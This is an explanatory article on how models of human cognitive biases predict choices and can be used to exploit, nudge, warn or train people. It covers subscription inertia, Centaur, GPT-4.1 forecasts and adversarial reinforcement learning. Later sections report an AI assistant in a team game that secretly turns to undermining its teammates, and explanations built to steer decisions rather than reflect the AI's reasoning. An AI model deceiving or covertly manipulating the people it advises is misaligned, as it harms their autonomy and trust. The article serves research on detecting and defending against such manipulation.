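# Using models of human cognitive biases to defend people against manipulation

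## What a bias model is and four ways to use one

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard of judgement or choice. One common standard is that wording alone should not change a decision. People depart from it when they choose differently because the same outcome is described as a loss instead of a gain. A bias model is any model that predicts how a person will depart from such a standard, or which influence will sway them. It can be a psychological theory with two or three parameters, or a machine-learning system trained on millions of past choices. A person's bias profile is the set of stored predictions about them, whether about their biases, personality or moments of weakness.

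Sellers have an obvious use for a bias profile. It is harder to say whether the same predictions can protect the person they describe, since a defender and an exploiter start with the same information and differ only in how they use it.

### A subscription that renews itself

Suppose a newspaper offers a reader a cheap four-week trial that becomes a full-price subscription unless the reader cancels. The newspaper's model predicts that this reader will stay with the default, which is whatever happens if they do nothing. Economists call this tendency inertia.

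Inertia can be very strong. In *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026) ran an experiment on 1.4 million readers who had reached the paywall of a large European newspaper. They randomly assigned readers trial offers that would either renew automatically or end by themselves. They estimate that inertia-prone subscribers who no longer wanted the paper had an 85% chance each month of failing to cancel. At that rate, about 38% of them would still be paying six months later.

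Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) found something similar using a different method in *Selling Subscriptions*. When a bank replaces a payment card, the subscriber usually has to enter the new details, so doing nothing ends the subscription. Across ten American subscription services, retention fell by about 8 percentage points a month around a card replacement and by 2 points in other months. Their models imply that inertia roughly doubles what sellers earn from a given group of subscribers, though the gain ranges from 14% for one service to more than 200% for others.

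### Exploit, nudge, warn or train

The newspaper can exploit the prediction by giving the self-renewing offer to the readers it expects to forget. British insurers did something similar. *General insurance pricing practices* (2020), a report by the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British insurers, described firms that worked out which customers were likely to renew and then raised those customers' prices year after year. For a typical risk, new customers paid £285 for motor insurance, while customers who had stayed more than five years paid £370. For buildings insurance the figures were £130 and £238. Many customers did not know about this practice. The regulator calculated that 6 million policyholders paid high prices in 2018, and that they would have saved £1.2 billion by paying the average for their risk.

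Exploiting a bias is not always so profitable. In the newspaper experiment, the auto-renewing offer raised revenue in the short term, but it cut the number of readers who took any subscription during the promotion by 35%, and the number who subscribed at any point over 20 months by 23%. Miller and colleagues also simulated a newspaper that used readers' earlier reading behaviour to target its offers. The best offer for each reader depended mainly on how much they valued the newspaper, and predicting who was naive about their own inertia added little.

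A second use is to nudge. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the term, define a nudge as a change in how options are presented that predictably steers choice without forbidding any option or much altering people's financial incentives (cited in Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, 2017). The newspaper could nudge our reader by ending the trial unless they ask to continue. Or a regulator could require it to ask subscribers every six months whether they want to continue, which Einav and colleagues estimate would remove a little under half of the extra revenue from inertia.

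A nudge of this sort doesn't reduce people's inertia, and often depends on it. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff give the example of Save More Tomorrow, a pension scheme in which employees agree now to raise their contributions when they get future pay rises. Agreeing is easy because the sacrifice comes later, and inertia then keeps people enrolled. The scheme uses the same psychology as the newspaper's trial, but to help people save.

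The newspaper, or a program working for the reader, could also warn the reader. The law firm Carson McDowell (2026) notes that British rules due to take effect in January 2027 will require traders to send reminders before a subscription renews. Those reminders don't need a bias model, but a model could be used to choose whom to warn, when, and in what words. For example, the warning could say "you have forgotten to cancel your last three trials" instead of "your trial ends on Friday". A warning that appears at the moment of a suspected attempt at influence is called a just-in-time warning.

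Finally, someone could train the reader, for instance to set a cancellation reminder on the day they sign up for any trial. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff call this a boost, an intervention that builds people's own competence to decide, which they can then use or ignore. A boost has to be visible because it needs the person's cooperation. The reader could also use the habit with the next gym or insurer, which the newspaper's reminder wouldn't cover. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff suggest a practical test for distinguishing a boost from a nudge. If behaviour returns to its old state once the intervention stops, it was probably a nudge, and if the change lasts, it was more likely a boost.

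Warnings don't fit neatly into either nudges or boosts. Sunstein counts them as "educative nudges", while Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff see a large overlap between these and what they call short-term boosts, which improve performance in one setting only. In their example from medical statistics, doctors and patients reason better about a test result when someone restates the probabilities as counts of people, but this helps only with that problem. When researchers taught people to restate probabilities themselves, the skill was intact 15 weeks later.

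Debiasing is a broader term than boosting. It covers any attempt to reduce a bias in someone's judgement, by training, feedback, prompts or a change to the task. Inoculation, or prebunking, is training that teaches people about a manipulation tactic before they encounter it.

A regulator can also protect people without changing their biases or the firm's predictions. After its findings on insurance, the FCA proposed that firms should charge renewing customers no more than equivalent new ones, and its *General insurance pricing practices market study* ended in final rules in May 2021. A rule like that makes it less profitable for firms to know which customers will stay. Any defence that relies on customers' own awareness has to be judged against this alternative.

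### When steering becomes manipulation

Manipulation is influence that exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making, usually without their noticing. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) argues that influence must be hidden to count as manipulation. Persuasion offers people reasons or incentives, and coercion leaves them only one acceptable option, but in both cases they know what is happening and make the decision themselves.

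Susser and colleagues count a nudge as manipulative when it is hidden and exploits a vulnerability. Their example is a martini lover who ought not to drink. Friends who openly parade martinis in front of this person are tempting them, but the person still decides whether to drink. Other friends, worried about the drinking, quietly post articles on the calories in alcohol where the person will see them. By this definition the second group are manipulators, even though the person would agree with their aim. A hidden nudge can therefore be manipulative even when its purpose is good, so a protective tool can manipulate the people it protects.

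The newspaper's renewal clause may be in plain view, but the reader doesn't know that a model selected them for it because they forget things. This arguably counts as hidden influence, since Susser and colleagues include influence that undermines assumptions people can usually rely on, and most readers would assume that everyone sees the same offer.

Microtargeting means choosing or writing a message for a person based on data or inferences about them. It is not manipulative in itself, but Susser and colleagues treat close targeting as an aggravating condition because it lets the manipulator aim at a particular person's weakness. A dark pattern, which doesn't require a profile of the user, is a design or conversational tactic that steers users against their own interests, such as a cancel button buried four menus deep.

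Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation must be hidden, but Anne Barnhill, whom they discuss, counts blatant guilt trips as manipulative. The disagreement matters to anyone who wants to defend people by showing them their own profiles. If manipulation must be hidden, then telling the reader "we chose this offer because you tend to forget" ends the manipulation, even if the reader still signs up, forgets and loses the same amount of money. Susser and colleagues would say that the decision is now the reader's own.

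### Who sets the standard

A model can predict perfectly that our reader will keep paying without showing whether that is a mistake. Einav and colleagues fitted two explanations to the same card data. In the first, a subscriber should cancel as soon as the value of a month's service, *u*, falls below its price, *p*, but considers cancelling only with probability *λ* each month. The average estimate of *λ* was 0.18, which means a subscriber considers cancelling about once every five or six months. In the second, subscribers consider it every month, but cancelling takes effort that they would pay *κ* to avoid, so they cancel only once *u* − *p* falls below −*κ*.

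On the first account, people who pay for a paper they no longer value are making a mistake by their own standards, but on the second they are not, because the saving isn't worth the bother. The two models fit about equally well for half the services, and the inattention model fits slightly better for the rest. Einav and colleagues think inattention probably matters more but call the evidence circumstantial.

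Somebody has to choose the standard. The FCA chose the average price for a customer's risk. Economists who study subscriptions compare value with price. Psychologists have disputed the choice for decades. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff explain that the research programme that produced most of the familiar biases measured people against logic, probability theory and the axioms of rational choice. Researchers who study simple rules of thumb instead measure how accurate judgements turn out to be, and a rule that ignores most of the information can predict well while violating those axioms. Lawrence Phillips, an early critic, complained in 1983 that experimenters almost never showed people their inconsistencies or invited them to resolve them. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig (2016) therefore treat a catalogue of biases as only one way to understand how people decide with limited time, information and computing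 power.

A defensive tool can apply a standard that its user doesn't share. For example, a program might press a user to cancel every subscription they seldom open, even though they pay for a newspaper because they want it to survive.

### Traits are not biases

Much of the evidence on targeted messages concerns personality traits such as extraversion. A trait is a lasting tendency in how someone feels and behaves. Unlike a bias, it does not depart from a standard, so an extravert who likes a lively advert has made no error. Findings about adverts matched to personality are therefore not direct evidence that anyone can target biases such as a person's inertia or fear of losses.

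They are still relevant because the procedure is the same. Someone infers a characteristic from data, picks a message to suit it and sends it, and in either case a third party could tell the target what the sender inferred. Susser and colleagues use a broad category that covers "cognitive, emotional, or other decision-making vulnerabilities". One of their cases is a leaked 2017 Facebook document which, according to press reports, described how advertisers could reach teenagers at moments when they felt like failures. Facebook denied that it offered tools to target people by emotional state. Feeling like a failure may well make a person easier to sell to, even though it is neither a bias nor a trait.

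A seller also doesn't need to measure the bias itself, because even a record of one cash advance is a crude bias model. Einav and colleagues looked separately at the 1.4% of consumers who had used their card for a cash advance, an expensive way to borrow that economists read as a sign of low financial sophistication. Inertia raised sellers' revenue considerably more from this group than from everyone else.

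The distinction between biases and traits also affects how researchers can measure a defence. For a bias, they can check whether the defence moves people's judgments closer to the standard. Because a trait has no correct answer, they can only test whether a message matched to it has lost its advantage over an unmatched one.

### Noticing and resisting

Detection is noticing an attempt at influence, or labelling it correctly. Resistance is being less moved by it, which researchers measure through attitudes or choices. Detection does not necessarily lead to resistance. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff point out that a person who can see that a default exists may not see how it changes their own behaviour, and seeing this may not be enough to make them behave differently.

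The newspaper experiment shows how the two can separate. Miller and colleagues estimate that about 46% of readers were prone to inertia and that only 8% or so of those were naive about it. The rest behaved as if they knew they would fail to cancel, and many of them turned the self-renewing offer down. Yet knowing did not make them any better at cancelling. Among inert readers who understood their own inertia, the estimated monthly chance of failing to cancel an unwanted subscription lay between 73% and 94%. For the naive readers the estimate was, if anything, lower, though very imprecise. Awareness helped when a single refusal settled the matter, and seems to have done little once the reader had to remember something every month. (Miller and colleagues inferred this awareness from choices through a model. They did not ask readers what they knew.)

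Many of the readers who declined the trial protected themselves by giving up something they wanted, since they would have accepted it if it had ended automatically. Similarly, a person who suspects every message will reject the honest ones along with the manipulative ones.

Any attempt to use a bias model as a defence raises four questions: whether the tool predicts correctly, whether the person notices the influence, whether the person then acts differently, and who holds the profile. Miller and colleagues used the newspaper's data on readers' clicks to build their predictions before any offer appeared. With such predictions, a newspaper could send a forgetful reader a reminder one month and an offer that renews automatically the next, and the reader would see the messages but not the prediction behind them.

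## How well models predict a person's biased choices

A bias model can protect people only if it predicts their choices correctly. One group of researchers trained a language model on millions of choices from psychology experiments. Another gave general-purpose language models a record of a person's conversation and had them predict that person's next choice. Both kinds of model often predict choices fairly well, but there is much less evidence that they can predict which people a particular wording or default option will sway.

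### Centaur

Psychologists usually write a separate model for each kind of task. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, but not how they learn or plan. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to cover all such tasks with a single model, which they called Centaur. They gathered data from 160 experiments in which 60,092 participants made about 10.7 million choices. They rewrote each participant's session as plain text, with the instructions, what the person saw and every choice in order. The collection is called Psych-101, and most of its experiments study learning and decision-making. In a typical experiment, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines and learn which pays better.

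Binz and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, on these transcripts. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on new data. Adjusting all 70 billion parameters would be expensive, so they used low-rank adapters, which leave the original parameters alone and add a small correction. A layer of the model multiplies its input *X* by a large matrix of parameters *W*. With an adapter, the layer's output becomes

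*Y* = *XW* + *αXL*₁*L*₂

Training leaves *W* fixed and changes only *L*₁ and *L*₂, while *α* scales the correction. If *W* has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it holds 64 million numbers, whereas *L*₁ (8,000 rows by 8 columns) and *L*₂ (8 rows by 8,000 columns) together hold 128,000. The adapters added 0.15% to the size of Llama, and training took about five days on one processor. Training penalized only errors in predicting people's responses, so Centaur did not learn to complete the experimenters' instructions.

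For the main test, Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and had it predict the choices of the other 10%. They scored it by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the choice the person made. Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. These scores correspond to a typical probability for the person's choice of about 64% from Centaur and 57% from the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

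Centaur also did well on tasks outside its training data. Psych-101 includes a learning task about spaceships looking for treasure, and Centaur predicted choices in a version about magic carpets better than the specialised model did (0.51 against 0.61, where lower is better). In a game with three slot machines, Centaur scored 0.42, while the specialised model, which Binz and colleagues had fitted to a game with two machines, scored 0.98. Centaur also improved on Llama in a test of logical reasoning, a subject they had deliberately left out of the training data.

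In these results, Centaur predicted new people's choices using only the task and each person's earlier choices in the same session. Binz and colleagues would like to add age, personality and socioeconomic status to its input. They used one set of parameters for all participants in each specialised model, so Centaur was not compared with models fitted to individuals.

### Habit or task

Several critics have asked what Centaur's predictions are based on. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu attribute much of its advantage over specialised models to patterns in the order of people's choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. They found that Centaur beat the specialised models even when its input contained no psychological task. In other tasks, Centaur did worse than those models once Xie and Zhu removed the history of choices.

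Researchers at Zhejiang University ran a similar test in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025). They took the four tasks that Centaur predicted best and altered the text in three ways: removing the instructions, removing everything except the choices, or replacing the instructions with an order always to answer "J". A model that relied on understanding the task should have dropped to about chance without the instructions, and should have answered "J" when told to. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced, and on two of the four when only the choices were left. However, it did significantly worse with every altered version than with the full text, so it was making some use of the task information.

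Predicting from habit is reasonable when, for example, someone has picked the left-hand machine nine times in a row. But a defender needs to know what the person would do if the offer were worded differently, and a model that mostly continues the person's pattern may predict the same choice for both wordings.

Other critics object to Centaur as a theory. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls it a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, and notes that before final publication its creators toned down their claim to have the first unified model of cognition. A protective tool could work without a theory of the mind. But *Centaur: A model without a theory* also argues that simple changes to an experiment, or absurd instructions, can make Centaur behave in wildly implausible ways. This is more worrying for such a tool, because someone designing a manipulative offer has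 every reason to try things that aren't in the training data.

Binz's group does not seem to have answered these critics point by point, but two of its later papers are relevant. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled a larger collection, Psych-201, with 208,021 participants. On new tasks from it, Centaur again predicted people better than the model it was built from. The improvement was modest (a standardised difference of 0.28), but it is evidence against the idea that Centaur had only memorised its training experiments. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choice histories.

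*A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) presents CORE, a model with about 450,000 parameters built from a few established ideas about memory and learning. CORE predicted choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies, though it had the advantage of training on other participants from the same experiments. When used to simulate people, it reproduced 50 of 67 effects reported in the original studies, including all 11 concerning how people explore their options. The effects it missed include a framing effect in moral dilemmas and a shift in shoppers' preferences when a seller adds an inferior third product. A model that predicts choices better on average can therefore still miss the kind of bias a seller would use.

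### Six classic problems in a chatbot

Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, tested biases directly. They recruited people online to talk to a chatbot, which ended the conversation with one of six classic decision problems. Three were about framing, the way someone describes the options. In one of them, 100 people are trapped in a tunnel, and the participant chooses between a plan that certainly saves 25 and a plan with a one in four chance of saving everyone. Other participants read that 75 people would certainly die under the first plan. The remaining three problems were about status quo bias, a preference for whatever is already in place.

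Pilli and Nallur had 1,648 participants after exclusions. Judging by the group sizes, each person saw one version of one problem and made one choice. The researchers measured bias by comparing the groups that saw different versions.

They also varied the conversation before the choice. Some people answered easy questions, such as whether they liked pop music. Others compared four musicians, each described by reference to the earlier ones, and had to remember the details of the fourth. People found the comparison much more mentally demanding, and it made some biases stronger. The framing effect in the tunnel problem was weak and not statistically significant after the easy conversation but strong after the hard one. Status quo bias did not change much.

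Pilli and Nallur then asked GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI, to play each participant and make the same choice. They gave it the problem alone, the problem and the person's demographic details, or the problem, those details and the conversation. Every problem had two options, so guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the size of the bias in people after the easy and the hard conversation, measured by Cohen's *h*. This measures the gap between two proportions, and 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large. An asterisk marks a statistically significant bias.

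| Problem | What differed between groups | Bias in people (easy / hard) | GPT-4.1, problem alone | With demographics | With conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel rescue | Lives saved or lives lost | 0.21 / 0.73* | 52% | 62% | 60% |
| Restaurant | Distance in miles or minutes | 0.29 / 0.14 | 47% | 48% | 48% |
| Car or public transport | A note about carbon emissions, or none | 0.23 / 0.57* | 34% | 47% | 63% |
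| Road-safety budget | Which split is already in place | 0.78* / 0.79* | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Investment | Which stock the person already holds | 0.08 / 0.04 | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| College job | Which job the person already has | 0.46* / 0.58* | 61% | 56% | 53% |

(For the college job, the results that Pilli and Nallur give for separate conditions average about 56% with the conversation, not 53%.)

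GPT-4.1 was most accurate on the investment problem, where people showed no status quo bias. Its accuracy was about the same whichever stock the participant already held, and its predictions showed almost no bias either. Most likely, it identified the more popular stock and predicted that nearly everyone would choose it.

In some conditions, Pilli and Nallur found that GPT-4.1 was mostly right even though it predicted the same choice for every participant. When the road-safety budget was already split equally, it predicted that all 137 participants would keep it that way, and 117 did. When people chose between car and public transport after a hard conversation, without a note about emissions, it predicted the car for all 44 and was right about 38 (86%).

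The conversation improved some of GPT-4.1's predictions, but accuracy barely changed when Pilli and Nallur replaced the participants' replies with random text. The improvement therefore came mostly from the chatbot's side of the conversation, which was the same for everyone in a given condition apart from its topic. They warn that language models can infer a person's susceptibility from dialogue and demographics alone, but their results better support a narrower claim, that a model can sometimes predict how most people will choose in a given situation.

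### Why a choice is not a bias

A biased person is someone who would have chosen differently under the other wording. Pilli and Nallur's participants each saw only one wording, so nobody knows which of them were biased. Someone who chose the certain rescue after reading about lives saved might also have chosen it after reading about deaths.

Comparing groups that read different wordings gives only a range for how many people the wording affected. Suppose 60% of one group choose a plan with a certain outcome over a risky one when they read about lives saved, and 40% of a similar group choose it when they read about deaths. The wording must have moved at least 20% of people towards the certain plan, but it could have moved as many as 60% if the other 40% reacted in the opposite way. A tool that warns individuals would need to warn 20% of people in the first case and everyone in the second.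 To test such a tool, researchers would need to give the same people both versions, far enough apart in time that they don't just repeat their first answer, and check whether the model had predicted who would switch.

Another problem with the transport question is that it may not measure bias. One group read a note about how much giving up the car cuts a commuter's carbon dioxide emissions, and the other did not. New information can be a good reason to choose differently, so a model that predicts the note's effect may be predicting a reasonable response, which a defender would have no reason to prevent.

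### Exaggerated biases and newer models

Pilli and Nallur also checked whether models showed a bias where groups of people did. They made 12 comparisons, using six problems in two kinds of conversation, and people showed a significant bias in six of them. Given a plain instruction to act as a study participant, GPT-4.1 matched the human result in nine of the 12. When told to "be highly susceptible to cognitive biases", it showed a bias in 11 and matched the human result in only seven. That instruction raised its bias on the investment problem from almost nothing to an *h* of about 2.8, close to the maximum.

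Even with the plain instruction, GPT-4.1 exaggerated most of the biases that people had. For the college job, its *h* was about 2.8, while people's was around 0.5. We would expect this if a model predicts the same answer for everyone in a group, because a wording that sways a minority of people then appears to sway all of them. Pilli and Nallur set the models to give their most likely answer every time, which probably made the exaggeration worse. A defender who used such a model to decide which offers need a warning would overestimate the danger of many of them.

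The newer GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1 under the plain instruction, matching people in four of the 12 comparisons. When told to act biased, it matched them in eight, one more than GPT-4.1. These results are for groups of people, and they are rough because there were only 12 comparisons.

Post-training, the stage at which developers turn a model that continues text into a useful assistant, may explain part of the difference. In the Psych-201 paper, Binz and colleagues found that post-training made models worse at predicting human choices, and that the loss grew from one generation of Alibaba's Qwen models to the next. Reasoning tasks were among the worst affected, perhaps because developers train models to give correct answers and people often give wrong ones. Binz and colleagues did not test OpenAI's models, so this is only a plausible explanation for GPT-5. They also gave the models the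 details they had about each participant, such as age, education, diagnoses and questionnaire scores, and found almost no improvement in predicting that person's choices.

More recent models have similar trouble. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash against Chiron, a model they had trained on questionnaires, personal writing and experiments. Given part of what a person had answered or written, the general-purpose models predicted the rest correctly 39% to 42% of the time, and Chiron 50%. (Many of the questions had more than two possible answers, so these figures aren't comparable with those for GPT-4.1.)

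Ye and colleagues also had the models simulate experiments, and compared the size of 25 effects with the published results. The general-purpose models were off by between 1.3 and 3.9 standard deviations on average. For comparison, psychologists usually call an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large. Chiron, which was trained on simulated groups whose answers varied as much as real people's do, was off by 0.22, so specialised training seems to correct much of the exaggeration. But Ye and colleagues did not test whether Chiron can predict which individuals a change of wording will sway.

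### How many warnings would reach the right people

Suppose a company adds a warning system to a shopping assistant with 1,000 users, of whom 300 are susceptible to a certain kind of offer. If the system classifies 63% of each group correctly, it will warn 189 of the 300 susceptible users and wrongly warn 259 (37%) of the other 700. Only 42% of the 448 warnings will go to susceptible users, and 111 susceptible users will get no warning.

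If *s* is the share of users who are susceptible and *a* is the predictor's accuracy for both groups, the share of warnings that reach the right people is

*sa* / [*sa* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *a*)]

If 30% of users are susceptible to a bias, and a predictor is equally accurate for those who are and those who aren't, then at 76% accuracy about 58% of its warnings go to susceptible users. Raising that share to 80% would require about 90% accuracy. The share is lower for rarer biases. If only 10% of users are susceptible, a predictor with 76% accuracy sends about a quarter of its warnings to susceptible users.

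The 63% and 76% are how often GPT-4.1 correctly predicted choices in the transport and investment problems. This example generously assumes that it can predict susceptibility equally well, which nobody has shown. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because a program that never warned anyone would be correct for 70% of the users in this example.

Predictions this weak may still be useful to a seller, who can profit from a small average improvement over many customers. Researchers have also trained models specifically to exploit predictions of people's choices. Each mistake matters more in a protective tool, because people who keep getting pointless warnings may stop reading them.

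If a long, complicated conversation makes most people easier to sway, as Pilli and Nallur's results on mental load suggest, an assistant could also restate the options plainly before any important choice that follows one. It would do this for everyone, so it would not need a bias profile or have to guess who is susceptible. The evidence that such conversations make people easier to sway comes from only two of the three framing problems, and one of those is the transport question with its extra information. Pilli and Nallur did not test whether restating the options would help.

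## One model of human choice used to mislead and to help

A program that practises on a simulated person can learn to steer real people. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) demonstrated this with three simple computer games. In one game, they used the same model of human players to train two programs, one to increase its own winnings and the other to share the winnings fairly. Later researchers did something similar with explanations that accompany an AI's advice.

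### Practising on a simulated player

Dezfouli and colleagues first trained a recurrent neural network to imitate people playing a game. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps an internal state, a short list of numbers that summarises the items so far. After each round, the network received the player's last choice, the reward for it and what was now on the screen. It then updated its internal state and gave a probability for each choice the player could make next. These networks were tiny compared with Centaur. Between 3 and 10 units worked best for imitating human players, depending on the game.

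They then froze this network and used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, against it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and comes to favour the ones that score well. The adversary controlled what the simulated player saw or earned, and it scored when the player did what the researchers wanted. Training could take hundreds of thousands of steps, far too many to run with volunteers.

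Finally, the researchers tried the adversary on new people. In two of the games, the imitation network followed each person's choices and passed its internal state to the adversary. That state served as a profile of that person's biases, which the network built from scratch and updated after every choice.

### Three games

In the first game, people chose 100 times between two squares. Each choice brought either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Dan and Loewenstein (2019) designed the game for a competition in influencing choices, which they announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. The training data came from 484 earlier players. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay. It had to put exactly 25 rewards on each square over the whole game, so it could not simply pay people for choosing its target. The 157 new players still chose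 the target square 70% of the time, whereas equal rewards might lead us to expect 50%.

The adversary did this entirely through timing. It put rewards on the target when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose that one. After a run of early rewards, occasional ones were enough to keep people choosing the target. Some simulated players tended to return to the target right after trying the other square and getting no reward. After such a try, the adversary put a reward on the other square in the next round, when they would miss it.

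These tactics depended on how people learn. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's reward. The algorithm chose the target option 73% of the time against this adversary, but the model of human players chose it only 58% of the time. The adversary therefore lost most of its influence when it had been trained on the wrong model of the player.

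The second game tested whether people could hold back a habitual response. They had to press the space bar when they saw a common symbol and do nothing when they saw a rare one. The rare symbol had to appear in exactly 10% of the 350 trials, and the adversary controlled only the timing. It had no information about how each person was doing. Using a model of 770 people, it placed more of the rare symbols late in the game, when people made more mistakes, but spread them out enough that people did not become more alert. The 139 new players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. Dezfouli and colleagues left out anyone with 32 or more errors, so these results are for the more careful players.

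The third game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units of money and can send any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee returns 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the result. Volunteers played the investor, and 232 of them supplied training data by playing with a trustee that repaid at random. Dezfouli and colleagues then trained two trustees against the same imitation network, one to maximize its own earnings and the other to minimize the gap between the two players' total earnings.

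The selfish trustee, which played 209 people, repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than the random trustee or the fair one. The fair trustee, which played 155 people, also made large repayments early to encourage people who had sent very little, but later it repaid in proportion to what they sent. If someone sent 10 units, the trustee received 30 and returned about 10, which left both players with 20. The gap between the two players' earnings was significantly smaller than with the other two trustees. Both programs could open with generous repayments, so an investor may have had trouble telling them apart in the first few rounds.

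An adversary may also create situations that the original players never faced, where the imitation network could predict poorly. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small partly to limit this problem. Their adversaries did somewhat worse against people than in simulation (70% versus 76% in the first game). The researchers suggest this may be because the players they tested differed from those in the training data.

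### A handwritten rule that did as well

The 70% figure doesn't show that an adversary needs a model of its target, because a hand-written rule did about as well. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) reports that the rule reached 69.8% in the same game, with the same 25 rewards on each side. The researchers guessed that people are drawn to patterns, so their rule rewarded the target option at regular intervals that slowly lengthened, and broke off the pattern whenever the player tried the other option. It placed many of the other option's rewards where a player following the pattern would miss them.

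People earned less money by following the pattern. Players who split their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average, while the rest found 24.6. Someone choosing at random would expect 25.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues entered their rule in Dan and Loewenstein's competition and report that it beat every other entry. Yet the organisers conclude in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that quantitative models of choice were the most successful method. The two papers may be comparing different sets of entries, since some entries reacted to each player's choices and others fixed all the rewards in advance. Either way, one good guess about people in general seems to have worked about as well in this game as a network trained on 484 people.

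The choice of model seems to have mattered more in *Learning to Lie* (2025). In that study, an AI assistant behaved normally for ten rounds of a team game, then undermined the team for 15. It used a model of its teammates based on psychological theory with 12 teams and one trained on data with 13. Both groups scored below the level projected from their first ten rounds, and the assistant did more damage when it used the trained model. With so few teams, the evidence for that difference is tentative.

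### Which responses an adversary changes

In a news release from CSIRO (2021), the Australian research agency where he worked, Dezfouli called the experiments theoretical but said they would help people "better detect and avoid patterns which could be misused". In *Attractor Inversion*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, George, Iyer and colleagues proposed a way to detect such patterns. They fitted a network with only four units to people's behaviour in the choice game and the space-bar game. A network this small is easy to examine. Researchers can feed it the same event repeatedly, such as "chose the first square, no reward", and see what preference it settles on, which is called a fixed point.

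In the choice game, the adversary changed the network's fixed point for unrewarded choices of one square. Without an adversary, the network settled close to indifference, at about 56% to 44%. With one, it settled at about 75% in favour of the opposite option. The fixed points for rewarded choices did not change significantly. This fits the tactics that Dezfouli and colleagues described, which kept people choosing the target through unrewarded stretches and made most visits to the other square disappointing.

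In the space-bar game, the fixed point for the rare symbol also reversed. A fixed point describes what would happen if the same event kept repeating, but the rare symbol made up only a tenth of the trials, so the reversal is consistent with only two extra errors per person.

George and colleagues also report that a person's fixed point before any steering predicts how far an adversary can shift it (*r* = −0.60), and that the 36% of people who resisted were nearly indifferent to begin with. Part of this correlation may be an artefact. The units of their results suggest they measured susceptibility as the change from a person's starting value. If so, the correlation would be negative even if the values before and after steering were unrelated, because people who start low have further to rise.

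George and colleagues suggest that, as a defence, an auditor could fit such a network to each user's activity logs and flag users whose fixed points drift outside the normal range. But a platform that wanted to steer its users already has these logs, and could run the same calculation to find those who are easiest to steer.

### Explanations designed to produce a decision

Dezfouli and colleagues' adversaries mostly controlled rewards. Few advisers do that in real life, but an AI adviser usually controls how it explains its advice. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) tests whether someone could use a model of human behaviour to alter those explanations and so change what people decide.

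Each participant judged 15 cases with the help of an AI's recommendations. The four tasks were to decide whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, whether a passage is biased, and whether a passage is toxic. The AI's accuracy ranged from 62% on reoffending to 86% on toxicity. Participants also saw an explanation that gave each fact or word a number for how much it had contributed to the AI's answer. The ordinary explanations came from LIME and SHAP, two standard methods for estimating these numbers.

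Li and Yin first collected decisions from people who saw ordinary explanations, or explanations in which the researchers had randomly removed or enlarged some of the numbers. They then trained a small neural network, *H*, to predict each person's decision *y*:

*y* = *H*(*x*, *m*, *e*, *x* ⊙ *e*)

Here *x* is the list of facts about the case, *m* is the AI's recommendation (+1 or −1) and *e* is the explanation. The last term multiplies each fact by its number in the explanation, which lets the network learn how people shift attention to the facts the explanation highlights.

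To steer people, Li and Yin left *H* unchanged and searched for a new explanation, *e*′, that would make a chosen target decision *t* as likely as possible:

minimise *L*(*H*(*x*, *m*, *e*′, *x* ⊙ *e*′), *t*), where the numbers in *e*′ must add up to something with the same sign as *m*

The loss *L* is small when the network gives *t* a high probability. The condition on the sign means that the explanation still supports the AI's recommendation. The search started from random numbers and adjusted them slightly at each step. It stopped when the network gave the target decision a probability of about 90%, or after 100 steps. Li and Yin ran the search five times for each case and averaged the results.

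Suppose the AI recommends "over $50,000" for a woman, and the target decision is "under". The explanation's numbers must still add up to "over", but the search could put most of the weight on facts that people find unconvincing, so that they overrule the AI. The explanation did not reflect the AI's reasons, because the search started from random numbers and had no access to the AI model.

All this took only 15 decisions from each of 42 to 80 people per task. The network predicted decisions it had not trained on with 65% to 79% accuracy. Li and Yin give no baseline for these figures, such as how often people followed the AI, so it is hard to tell how much the network had learned about explanations.

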